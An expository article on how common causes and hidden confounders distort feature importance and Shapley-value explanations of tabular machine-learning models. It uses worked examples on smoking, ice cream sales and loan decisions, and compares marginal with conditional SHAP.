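# Common causes in tabular data and what they do to feature explanations

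## Causal graphs, common causes and feature explanations

A common cause is a variable that influences two or more others and so makes them correlated. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other. Tables of data about people, firms or patients contain many such correlations. A machine-learning model trained on such a table uses whatever correlations help it predict. Their origin hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a great deal when someone uses a feature-by-feature explanation of the model's predictions to judge what would happen if a feature changed.

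Each row of the table is a case (a patient, a loan, a day in a city). The columns are the features X₁ to Xₚ and the outcome Y, which the model is trained to predict. The trained model is a function f that takes the feature values x of one case and returns a prediction f(x). If training minimises squared error, the best possible f is the average outcome among cases with those feature values, E[Y | X = x], as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye note in *Null importance* (2026). The prediction f(x) is still distinct from the outcome Y. Typing a new feature value into the model can change f(x), but Y changes only if something happens in the world.

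### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It outlines a structural causal model, which is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the modeller leaves unexplained. *Causal Inference in Statistics*, an introductory textbook (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), defines X as a direct cause of Y if X appears in the function that assigns Y its value.

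The equations in a causal model have a direction, from cause to effect. Suppose the severity of a symptom, y, depends on the severity of a disease, x, through y = βx + u, where u is noise. Algebra permits the rearrangement x = (y − u)/β, but Pearl (2009) warns in *Causal inference in statistics*, a survey of the field, that a reader could take this to mean that the symptom influences the disease. The graph's arrows record the direction of influence. Most of a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, because omitting an arrow from X to Y rules out any direct influence of X on Y, whereas including one allows an influence of any strength.

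Three variables joined by two arrows form a chain, a fork or a collider, and larger graphs consist of these pieces. The three structures differ in how the two outer variables correlate, both in the full data and after conditioning on the middle variable, which means comparing only cases in which that variable has the same value.

A chain has the form X → Z → Y. For example, a school's funding affects its average test score, which affects the share of its pupils whom colleges accept. Funding and acceptance are correlated across schools, but not among schools with the same average score, because funding affects acceptance only through the score.

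In a fork, X ← Z → Y, Z is a common cause of X and Y. For example, higher temperatures (Z) raise both ice cream sales (X) and violent crime (Y). Among days with the same temperature, the remaining variation in sales and crime comes from noise. If the two noise terms are independent, sales and crime are also independent on those days. But if something else raises both, such as a public holiday, the noise terms share a cause and sales and crime remain somewhat correlated.

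A collider is a variable caused by two others, as in X → Z ← Y. Here the pattern is reversed, and holding Z fixed can make independent X and Y dependent. For example, two fair coins are tossed independently, and a bell rings whenever at least one lands heads. Among the tosses on which the bell rang, the first coin shows heads with probability two in three, but this drops to one half if the second coin also shows heads. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell add that holding an effect of the collider fixed can also create dependence. If an unreliable witness reports every real ring, but also reports a ring half the time when there was none, then the probability that the first coin shows heads given a report is four in seven, and it drops to one half if the second coin also shows heads.

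Colliders are common in tables because a column can be an effect of the outcome. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a patient's blood glucose reading depends on whether the patient has diabetes and on how much carbohydrate the patient ate at breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 per unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is therefore average both for healthy patients who ate 100 units and for diabetic patients who ate none. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrate are less likely to have diabetes, even though one breakfast doesn't affect whether someone has the disease.

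| Shape | Arrows | X and Y in the full data | X and Y with Z held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X → Z → Y | correlated | independent |
| Fork | X ← Z → Y | correlated | independent |
| Collider | X → Z ← Y | independent | correlated |

The entries for the chain and the fork are identical, so the same correlations are consistent with X causing Y through Z and with X having no effect on Y. Pearl concludes more generally that causal claims never follow from associations alone, because each rests on at least one causal assumption that cannot be tested with observational data.

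In a posthumous 1956 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause, and that holding that cause fixed makes them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) reviews several proposed counterexamples, including entangled states in quantum physics, and describes the principle as a forerunner of the condition that links causal graphs to probabilities today.

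A common cause is measured if it is a column of the table and hidden if it is not, which makes a large difference in practice. A feature that predicts the outcome only because both depend on a common cause is a proxy feature, as ice cream sales would be in a table for forecasting crime.

### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose a city wonders whether limiting ice cream sales would reduce crime. Its records include days when sales happened to be low, but it needs to know about days when sales are low because the city limited them.

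An intervention, do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In the equations, the constant x replaces the function for X, and every other equation stays the same. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear and the rest stay. Conditioning on X = x, by contrast, only selects the cases in which X already had that value. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out in the chapter *The Effects of Interventions* that the notation rests on the assumption that the intervention has no side effects, meaning that it directly alters only X.

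Their textbook gives equations for the fork: sales are X = 4Z plus noise and crimes are Y = Z/10 plus noise, with the temperature Z in degrees Fahrenheit. Some numbers, invented for the purpose, complete the model. Let the temperature average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, let the noise in sales have a standard deviation of 20, let both noises average zero, and let everything follow a normal distribution. Average sales are then 280 and average crimes 7. The slope of crimes on sales is their covariance, 4 × 0.1 × 100 = 40, divided by the variance of sales, 16 × 100 + 400 = 2,000, which comes to 0.02. Hence:

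E[Y | X = x] = 7 + 0.02 · (x − 280)

E[Y | do(X = x)] = 7

Days with 380 sales have 9 crimes on average, and days with 180 sales have 5. If the city forces sales down to 180, the average number of crimes stays at 7, because the equation for crimes contains only temperature and noise, and the city changes neither. Both formulas are correct. A forecaster needs the one in which crimes rise with sales, which a model trained on the sales column alone would learn, while a mayor choosing a policy needs the one in which crimes stay the same whatever the city does to sales.

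### Back-door paths and adjustment

All the association in that example comes from the path X ← Z → Y. A back-door path from one variable to another is a path that starts with an arrow into the first, and it can carry non-causal association. To estimate the effect of X on Y from records, we must block every back-door path between them. A set of variables S blocks a path if S contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path. S also blocks a path with a collider on it if S contains neither the collider nor any of the collider's effects.

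The back-door criterion combines two conditions: S contains nothing that X affects, directly or indirectly, and S blocks every back-door path from X to Y. When both hold,

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) · P(S = s)

This is the back-door adjustment formula. Adjustment means estimating an effect by comparing only cases that are alike in chosen variables. The formula does this within each value s and then averages over the values. Ordinary conditioning gives the same sum, except that it weights each s by P(S = s | X = x), its share among cases with X = x, instead of P(S = s), its share in the entire population.

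When Z is the single common cause of X and Y, setting X from outside does not change the distribution of Z, because Z's equation stays the same. It also does not change how Y responds to X and Z. Setting X removes the arrow from Z to X, so Z no longer varies with X, and the weights are therefore given by its marginal distribution P(Z = z).

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the formula to a drug that half of 700 patients chose to take. Sex affected both the choice and the chance of recovery. Of the 357 men, 87 took the drug, and 93% of them recovered, compared with 87% of the men who did not take it. Of the 343 women, 263 took the drug, and 73% of them recovered, compared with 69% of the women who did not. When the sexes are pooled, the drug looks harmful, because about 78% of those who took it recovered, compared with 83% of those who did not. This distortion of an estimated effect by a common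 cause of the supposed cause and the outcome is called confounding. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of all 700 patients gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does, a gain of five percentage points.

The formula depends on the right choice of S, which has to come from the graph. If the third variable were blood pressure measured after treatment, and the drug affected it, then adjusting for it would give a wrong answer and the pooled comparison would be right. If a common cause is hidden, the table has no column for it to sum over, and the numbers alone are not enough to show that one is missing. According to Pearl, statistical methods can neither detect nor correct confounding without some judgement about what causes what.

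### Shapley values

A feature attribution is a score for each feature saying how much it contributed to a prediction or an outcome. One widespread kind, the Shapley value, comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint gain among the players. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. Write v(S) for the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. In the form that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, with p features,

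φᵢ = (1/p!) · Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ]

where R runs over the p! possible orders and S_R contains the features that come before feature i in the order R. Many orders share the same S_R, so one can also sum over sets S, as Martin and Haufe do, and give each set the weight |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!.

Suppose a bank's model uses two features, income and debts, and predicts a default probability of 0.30 for the average applicant. For one applicant, it predicts 0.40 if only the income is known, 0.35 if only the debts are known, and 0.55 if both are. If income is added first, it contributes 0.10 and debts contribute 0.15. If debts are added first, they contribute 0.05 and income contributes 0.20. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of its contributions in the two orders, which is 0.15 for income and 0.10 for debts.

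These add up to 0.25, which is exactly the prediction of 0.55 minus the average of 0.30. That is a general rule. Along any one order the contributions lead step by step from v of the empty set, the average prediction, to v of the full set, f(x), and everything in between cancels. So

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. With correlated features, the Shapley values also depend on how one averages over the features outside S, and researchers disagree about how to do this. In all these calculations, the value function v is computed from the model f, and the real outcome Y is used only to train the model.

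### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Attributions divide up a prediction that the model has already made, but people affected by a decision often want something else. Chen and colleagues describe applicants who have been refused a bank loan and want to know what they would have to change to get one.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in feature values that would have changed the decision. Suppose the model refuses a 24-year-old with an income of 28,000 and six open credit accounts. One counterfactual explanation is that it would have approved the same application if the income had been 33,000. Others are that it would have done so if the applicant had had four open accounts, or if the applicant had been 35. All three can be true of f at once.

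Recourse is an action a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, such as closing two accounts. Turning 35 is not an action, and a higher income is a result the applicant may or may not be able to bring about, by means that could change other columns as well. A counterfactual explanation describes a different row of the table, but determining whether the applicant can get to that row requires causal knowledge.

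### Explaining the model and explaining the outcome

Explaining the model means identifying which inputs change its output, while explaining the outcome means identifying which features change the real quantity that the model predicts. Raskutti and colleagues make this distinction precise by defining irrelevance for each. Feature j is irrelevant to the model if changing xⱼ alone never changes f(x), and causally irrelevant to the outcome if P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every value x.

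Neither kind of irrelevance implies the other. In a crime model trained on ice cream sales alone, sales are the only thing that moves the output, and their effect on crime is zero. The reverse also happens. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, built five small structural causal models and compared a Shapley-based importance score for a fitted model with the effect of setting each feature from outside:

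| Feature | Importance to the model | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of Y | high | yes |
| Middle of a chain that ends in Y | high | yes |
| Start of the same chain | low | yes |
| Effect of Y | high | none |
| Effect of both Y and another feature | high | none |
| Shares a measured common cause with Y | low | none |

The start of the chain gets little credit because the model can predict just as well from the middle variable alone. The last row is reassuring only because the common cause, Z, is a column in the data, so the model gains nothing from X. Without that column, X becomes a proxy feature, like ice cream sales when temperature isn't recorded. Flaxman and colleagues chose these graphs to separate the two questions, so the table is evidence that the answers can differ, but not of how often they do in real data.

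Improving a model's predictions does not make its feature explanations causal. *xplainfi (2026)*, which describes an R package, distinguishes three possible targets of an importance analysis: one fitted model, the learning algorithm behind it, or the true prediction function of the process that generated the data. All three concern prediction. Even with unlimited data, the model that predicts crime from ice cream sales would still have its slope of 0.02. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if chance alone determines a feature's value, the feature is associated with the outcome if and only if it has a causal effect on it, but few features in ordinary tables are randomly assigned.

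Whether to explain the model or the outcome depends on who is asking. An applicant who only wants the loan needs an explanation of the model, since any change that moves f(x) across the bank's threshold is enough. Suppose the number of open accounts is a proxy feature, and past money troubles both led people to open accounts and make them more likely to default. Closing two accounts then gets the applicant the loan without changing their chance of default. An applicant who wants to be able to repay, or a bank that wants fewer defaults, needs an explanation of the outcome.

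## How a common cause enters a fitted model

Smokers tend to have yellow fingers, carry lighters and have damaged lungs. A table of patients might record finger color and whether each patient carries a lighter, but leave out smoking. The epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) uses the lighter to illustrate a common cause, because smokers carry one more often and carrying it is harmless. Adding a few invented numbers to this example shows how much weight a fitted model puts on columns that have no effect.

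### Stained fingers and lighters

Let U be how much a person smokes, X₁ how stained their fingers are, X₂ how many lighters they carry and Y how damaged their lungs are. All four are deviations from the average, in arbitrary units, and U has variance 1. The structural causal model is:

X₁ = U + e₁

X₂ = U + e₂

Y = U + e₃

The three noise terms have variance 1 and are independent of each other and of U, and all variables are normally distributed. The equation for Y contains neither X₁ nor X₂, so cleaning people's fingers or taking away their lighters does not affect their lungs.

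X₁, X₂ and Y each consist of U plus separate noise, so each has variance 2. Any two of them share only U, so each covariance is 1. A model that uses only the staining, X₁, has a slope of 1/2, which is the covariance of X₁ and Y divided by the variance of X₁. When someone's fingers are one unit more stained than average, on average half of that unit comes from heavier smoking and half from noise.

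With both columns, the weights w₁ and w₂ that minimise squared error solve two equations:

2w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

The best prediction is f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/3, which gives each feature a weight of 1/3 even though its real effect is zero. Any feature attribution computed from this model is based on those weights.

If the hospital adds a column for smoking, the best weights become 0 for staining, 0 for lighters and 1 for smoking, because Y is U plus noise that no column can predict.

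Without the smoking column, the hospital could add more proxies, such as the number of ashtrays owned or the smell of a coat. If there are k proxies, each equal to U plus its own unit-variance noise, the weight w of each solves 2w + (k − 1)w = 1, so w = 1/(k + 1).

| Proxy features (k) | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Variance of U left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
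| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) describes the same pattern more generally. When one hidden variable affects all p features by similar amounts, the length of the vector of errors in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√p. Bühlmann and Ćevid call this a blessing of dimensionality, and it does help with questions about one feature. But the sum of the weights approaches 1, so an explanation that groups the proxies as "appearance and belongings" would attribute nearly the whole effect of smoking to that group.

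Flaxman and colleagues ran a similar test using columns from a real study. They simulated outcomes with a hidden common cause and added a noisy copy of that cause as a feature with no effect of its own. They then estimated how far Y would move, in standard deviations, if the copy went from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, where the correct answer was zero. When the outcomes were linear, the estimate averaged 1.04 based on the copy's correlation with Y alone, and 0.37 based on a regression on all the columns. In two nonlinear settings the regression gave 0.06 and 0.23, compared with about 0.003 for columns of pure noise. Including the other columns removed much of the false effect, but the amount left varied greatly with how the outcome was generated.

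### Omitted-variable bias

The error in these weights has a general formula. Suppose Y = βX + γU + noise, and an analyst regresses Y on X alone. The slope is then

β + γδ

where δ is the slope from a regression of U on X. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes the extra term as a product of two regression coefficients: one for how the omitted variable goes with X, and one for how it goes with Y when X is held fixed. Statisticians know this as Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper, and econometricians as the omitted-variable bias formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022). The bias is zero if U has no effect on Y other than through X, or if U is uncorrelated with X. In the smoking example β = 0, γ = 1 and δ = 1/2.

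For several features at once, Bühlmann and Ćevid give the matrix version. In the notation used here, the fitted weights are β + b, with

b = Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, U) γ

The inverse of Cov(X) spreads the bias over the features according to their correlations with each other. A feature's bias therefore depends on which other columns are in the table as well as on its own link to the hidden cause.

The bias can be larger than the effect and have the opposite sign. Suppose doctors notice stained fingers and treat those patients earlier, so that each unit of staining really lowers lung damage by 0.2:

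Y = U − 0.2X₁ + e₃

In this version of the example, staining is protective, with a real effect of −0.2, but its fitted weight makes it look harmful. The weight is +0.30 when staining is the only column and −0.2 + 1/3, or about +0.13, when both columns are in the model. Adding more proxies reduces the error, because the weight with k features in all is −0.2 + 1/(k + 1). It reaches zero at four features and turns negative at five, but even with nine it is only −0.10, half the real effect.

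A more flexible model has the same problem. If Y = g(X) + h(U) + noise, the best possible prediction is

E[Y | X = x] = g(x) + E[h(U) | X = x]

and a neural network or a set of decision trees with enough data learns the sum of the two terms. Nothing in the recorded columns separates them. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the analysis of omitted-variable bias to machine-learning estimators, and points out that the more of the outcome's variation the recorded columns explain, the less room there is for the bias.

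### When someone changes the feature

The prediction (x₁ + x₂)/3 is as good as possible while fingers get stained in the usual way. Now suppose everyone dips their fingers in dye, in random amounts D with variance 2, the same variance the stains had before. This changes the model's inputs but not anyone's lungs.

Set aside e₃, which no model can predict. Before the dye, the remaining error was

U − (X₁ + X₂)/3 = (U − e₁ − e₂)/3

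with variance (1 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1/3. After the dye it is

U − (D + X₂)/3 = (2U − D − e₂)/3

with variance (4 + 2 + 1)/9 = 7/9. A model that had used only the lighters, with a weight of 1/2, would have an error of 1/2 before and after. So the staining column improved the predictions for as long as nobody interfered with it, and afterwards the model would have been better off without it.

The link between a feature and an outcome that share a cause can weaken without anyone planning it. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives yellow fingers as an example of a feature that predicts lung cancer without explaining it, and adds that smokers now take care to hide the habit. A model that relied on yellow fingers in older records would then do worse on today's patients, whereas a model built on smoking itself would still predict well. The paper offers this as an illustration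 and doesn't measure the drop in performance.

### More data and held-out tests

Collecting more patients doesn't correct the weights. *Causal Inference* explains that associations due to causal structure, unlike those due to chance, don't shrink as the study population grows. Staining has no real effect on lung damage, but in the regression of lung damage on staining alone, the 95% confidence interval narrows around 0.50 as patients are added. It would typically run from about 0.33 to 0.67 with 100 patients and from 0.48 to 0.52 with 10,000.

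Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, calls cross-validation "pointless" for removing the bias that a hidden common cause adds to the weights. Cross-validation repeatedly sets aside part of the table and tests the model on it, but smoking stains fingers in that part just as it does in the rest. A useful test would need data in which the common cause worked differently.

The misleading columns improve predictions on an ordinary held-out test. On new patients from the same hospital, the expected squared error, now including e₃, is 4/3 for the model with both proxies and 3/2 for the model with lighters alone. A model with the true causal weights, which are zero for each feature, predicts the average for everyone and has an error of 2, so ranking the three models by test error puts the causally correct one last.

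Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, simulated a factory in which batch size affects both energy use and the number of workers, but the number of workers does not affect energy use. He trained six kinds of model on all the columns of 8,000 batches, and their errors on another 8,000 ranged from 0.2% to 7.8% of energy use. He then used the models to predict what energy use would be if every batch had 300 units, and the errors ranged from 8.7% to 42%. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the largest error on the test batches but the smallest on the 300-unit prediction.

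All the models gave substantial importance to the number of workers. Batch size was a column in this table, so measuring a common cause doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly. But part of the failure arose because the ordinary models received the new batch size together with the old values of every other column, whereas in the simulated factory a different batch size also changes the number of workers. Fitting a separate model for each variable from its direct causes, and passing the change along the true graph, which analysts don't have in practice, gave errors below 1% for five of the six kinds of model.

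### Choosing among redundant features

When several columns carry much the same information, the training method partly determines how much weight each one gets. Suppose the hospital records the stain on each hand, the two readings are always equal, and there are no other columns. Any two weights that add up to 1/2 then give the same predictions. Many training methods choose among such weights by regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the error that training minimises. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, so it gives both hands equal weight. The lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is the same for every split into two positive weights. If the readings differ slightly, small measurement errors can determine which reading the lasso keeps, and it may drop the other entirely.

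Regularisation also changes how much credit a proxy gets. Suppose ridge regression adds the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error. In the original example, with smoking hidden, this penalty lowers the weights of staining and lighters from 1/3 to 1/4, closer to their true value of zero. But the same penalty does harm when the table contains smoking and staining. Without it, their weights are correctly 1 and 0. With it, they are 0.4 and 0.2, because splitting the credit between two weights reduces the sum of squares. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) calls this problem regularization-induced confounding, and warns that the bias can be extreme even when the data include every common cause and the model has the correct form. Janzing shows that ridge and lasso penalties can reduce the effect of a hidden cause, but he asks readers not to quote the result without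 its strong assumptions.

Tree models choose between correlated columns one split at a time. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that if the first trees happen to pick one of several correlated features, that feature keeps an advantage in later trees. They simulated five equally important features with pairwise correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, one feature took a growing share of the group's importance. When they averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees, its share stayed flat. On a breast cancer dataset, averaging raised a score for how well importance rankings agreed across repeated runs from 0.38 to 0.93.

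This is good evidence that importance rankings from a single boosted model can be arbitrary within a correlated group. Averaging makes the rankings reproducible, but it doesn't make them causal. In the smoking example, averaging would consistently assign stains and lighters about equal importance, even though neither causes the damage.

A model can even drop the real cause and keep the proxy. One of Zapata Gonzalez's six methods, symbolic regression, searches for a short formula that fits the data. Its formula for energy use contained productivity and the number of workers, but not batch size. The formula had a test error of 0.7%, but setting the batch size to 300 could not change its prediction, and its what-if error was 42%.

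Equal accuracy doesn't mean two models use the same features. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated car insurance data with known direct causes of claim cost. Both models were 98.6% accurate. The researchers ranked the features in each model by switching them on and off one at a time, keeping the others fixed, and averaging the change in the prediction. The logistic regression's top six features all described direct causes. In the random forest's ranking, two features describing accident severity came fourth and fifth, though accident severity was not a direct cause.

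### Where the hidden cause sits

Smoking distorts the weights because it affects the lungs by a route that bypasses every column in the table. A hidden cause that affects only the features can be harmless. Suppose stress makes people smoke more and drink more coffee, and the table records smoking S and coffee C but not stress V:

S = V + e₄

C = V + e₅

Y = S + e₆

All the terms on the right except S have variance 1 and are independent. Coffee is correlated with lung damage (their covariance is 1), but the best weights are 1 for smoking and 0 for coffee, which are the true effects. Stress affects the lungs only through smoking, so γ in the bias formula is zero once smoking is an input.

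More generally, if the columns include all the true causes of Y and none of its effects, and the noise in Y is independent of the columns, then the best predictor is the causal equation for Y itself, even if hidden variables make the columns correlated. Cheng and colleagues prove a related result for tables with no hidden variables and no effects of Y. If the model has learned the exact probabilities, and the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, then changing a feature in the model changes the average prediction if and only if that feature is a direct cause of Y.

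Deleting a column can make a harmless hidden variable harmful. If the hospital deletes the smoking column, stress becomes a hidden common cause of coffee and lung damage, and coffee gets a weight of 1/2.

Cheng and colleagues also simulated tables in which some of the variables were hidden. On average, the features that moved the model's predictions agreed with the list of right answers 84% to 99% of the time, but the list counts a proxy for a hidden direct cause as a right answer. If smoking were hidden, for example, stained fingers would count as a right answer for lung damage. This standard is reasonable for checking whether a model has picked up traces of the real causes, but a doctor can't use it to decide which features to change.

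When a true cause of Y is missing from the table, a second hidden variable can do harm even if it affects only features. Suppose smoking is hidden again, and working with dyes, W, also stains fingers, so that X₁ = U + W + e₁. The table omits W but includes hours spent at a dye works, X₃ = W + e₇, where W and e₇ are again independent with variance 1. These hours are uncorrelated with lung damage, but the best weights are 0.4 for staining and −0.2 for the hours, because among people with equally stained fingers, those who work with dyes probably smoke less. Staining is a collider between smoking and dye work, and the model holds it fixed. Statisticians call X₃ a suppressor, a feature that improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) cites earlier research in which attribution methods systematically assigned importance to suppressors that had no statistical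 association with the outcome.

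## Shapley values and the features left out

When smoking is missing from the hospital's table, the best model of lung damage is f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/3, where x₁ is the staining on a patient's fingers and x₂ is the number of lighters. Computing Shapley values for this model requires its output when only some of the features are known, but the formula can't produce an output for a patient with stained fingers and an unknown number of lighters. The two standard ways of filling in the missing value give the features different credit when they are correlated.

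### Marginal and conditional values

The marginal version draws the absent features from their overall distribution. In practice, software keeps the patient's known values, copies the rest from other rows of the table, and averages the model's outputs. The conditional version draws the absent features only from cases that share the patient's known values. If S is the set of known features and R the rest, then

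marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a patient has heavily stained fingers, x₁ = 2, and an average number of lighters, x₂ = 0, so the prediction is 2/3. When only the staining is known, the marginal version fills in the overall average number of lighters, 0, and gets 2/3. The conditional version fills in the average among people with equally stained fingers, 1, and gets (2 + 1)/3 = 1. Averaging over both orders of adding the features gives marginal Shapley values of 0.67 for staining and 0 for lighters, and conditional values of 0.83 and −0.17. The conditional value for lighters is negative because the patient carries fewer than expected given the stains.

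The most popular software for these calculations is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They defined v by the conditional average, which is hard to compute, so they approximated it with the marginal average. The approximation is exact if the features are independent. Researchers soon disagreed about which of the two averages was the real target.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued for the marginal version with a very small example. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. For a case in which both equal 1, the outputs are:

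| Known features | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional column, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so adding x₂ first raises the output by 1/2 and adding it second has no effect. Its Shapley value is the average, 1/4, so the unused feature gets as much credit as the one the model uses. In the marginal column, x₂ never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0 and x₁ gets the full 1/2.

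Formally, this does not violate the defining Shapley property that a player who adds nothing receives nothing, though it appears to. The property is about v, and the conditional v does change when x₂ becomes known. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) had already pointed out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that some versions credit features the model never uses. Advocates of Shapley values often cite a proof that only one division of credit has certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that this uniqueness means little when different choices of v give very different results.

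### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing and colleagues also gave a causal argument for the marginal version. They distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers someone types into the model, which normally match the real features but don't have to. The typed numbers are the only causes of the model's output, whatever the causal relationships in the world.

Suppose a hidden common cause Z, such as smoking, makes the inputs correlated. The path from the first input to the output that might cause confounding is X₁ ← Z → X₂ → f(X). It runs through X₂, which is itself an input and therefore known. Adjusting for X₂ blocks the path, so nobody needs to measure Z. The back-door adjustment formula then gives

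E[f(X) | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ f(x₁, x₂) · P(X₂ = x₂)

where the sum runs over the values of x₂. The right-hand side is the marginal average. The conditional version would replace P(X₂ = x₂) with P(X₂ = x₂ | X₁ = x₁), as if typing in a different stain reading also changed the number of lighters. For this reason many researchers call the marginal version "interventional".

The argument is sound, but it concerns interventions on the model's inputs. Janzing and colleagues note that their target variable is the output of the system "and not a property of the external world". Although a hidden common cause does not confound the effect of an input on the output, it can confound the effect of the real feature on the real outcome.

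They supported the argument with experiments on linear models. In one, they repeatedly drew four features at random from a dataset of smartphone motion readings, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The marginal values came closer, but this result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value.

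### Impossible rows and indirect influence

The main objection to marginal averaging is that it combines values that never occur together. If a table records age and whether a person has a driving licence, marginal averaging will evaluate the model on twelve-year-olds with licences. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a third column is the product of the first two. Keeping the first two values and copying the third from another row nearly always produces an impossible row. The training data contains no such rows, yet the model's outputs on them affect the explanation.

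Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the conditional average as the definition and developed ways to estimate it. They reasoned that v(S) should be the best guess at the model's prediction given only the features in S, and that the conditional average minimizes the expected squared error. In a simulation with ten correlated features, SHAP's standard approximation had a mean absolute error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best method. TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for tree models, had almost the same error as the standard approximation, at 1.181.

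The benchmark here was the conditional Shapley value, so this test was as one-sided as the one by Janzing and colleagues. The tenth feature had no influence on the simulated outcome, yet a method could score worse for giving it no credit. The simulation does show that the choice of version matters a great deal. Aas and colleagues found the same with a real model of mortgage default built on 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most of any group under their method and lowered it the most under the standard one.

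Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested both formulas against a right answer that came from neither. They simulated rows with 20 features, each a noisy reading of a hidden common cause that was 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five features followed the opposite value, which made those rows outliers. A model learned to identify the outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to the first five features. Marginal values failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values failed because they use spliced rows, and a row that mixes readings of 0 and 1 is itself an outlier, which the model flagged as one.

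That result is strong evidence that impossible rows can ruin an explanation. It is also a favourable case for the conditional version, since the outliers are unusual only because they break a correlation.

The other objection is that marginal values miss influence that passes through other features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for relying on the column for sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people, but the overall marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. Conditional values were similar for both models. The marginal value of zero correctly shows that changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output, but an auditor who looked only at this value would miss that the model still treats men and women much as before, through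 other columns.

Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited the impossible rows to make unfair models look fair. Their models discriminate on real rows but behave differently on the artificial rows SHAP generates, which hides the discrimination from the explanation.

But the conditional version can't settle such an audit either, because it gives credit to sex both when a model uses that column and when it uses an otherwise unrelated column that is correlated with sex. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22" and add that the conditional version's credits depend on which columns count as features. In the example with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, adding a third column that always equals the other two lowers the credit for x₁ from 1/4 to 1/6 when all three equal 1, although the model's formula is the same. Exact conditional values also require a separate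 conditional distribution for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

### Later analysis of the two versions

For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and a model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the marginal Shapley value of the first feature is β₁x₁. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, writes the conditional value as

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2) · (β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

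If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is zero, but the feature's Shapley value is ρβ₂x₁/2. The first feature is credited with part of the second feature's contribution, in proportion to their correlation.

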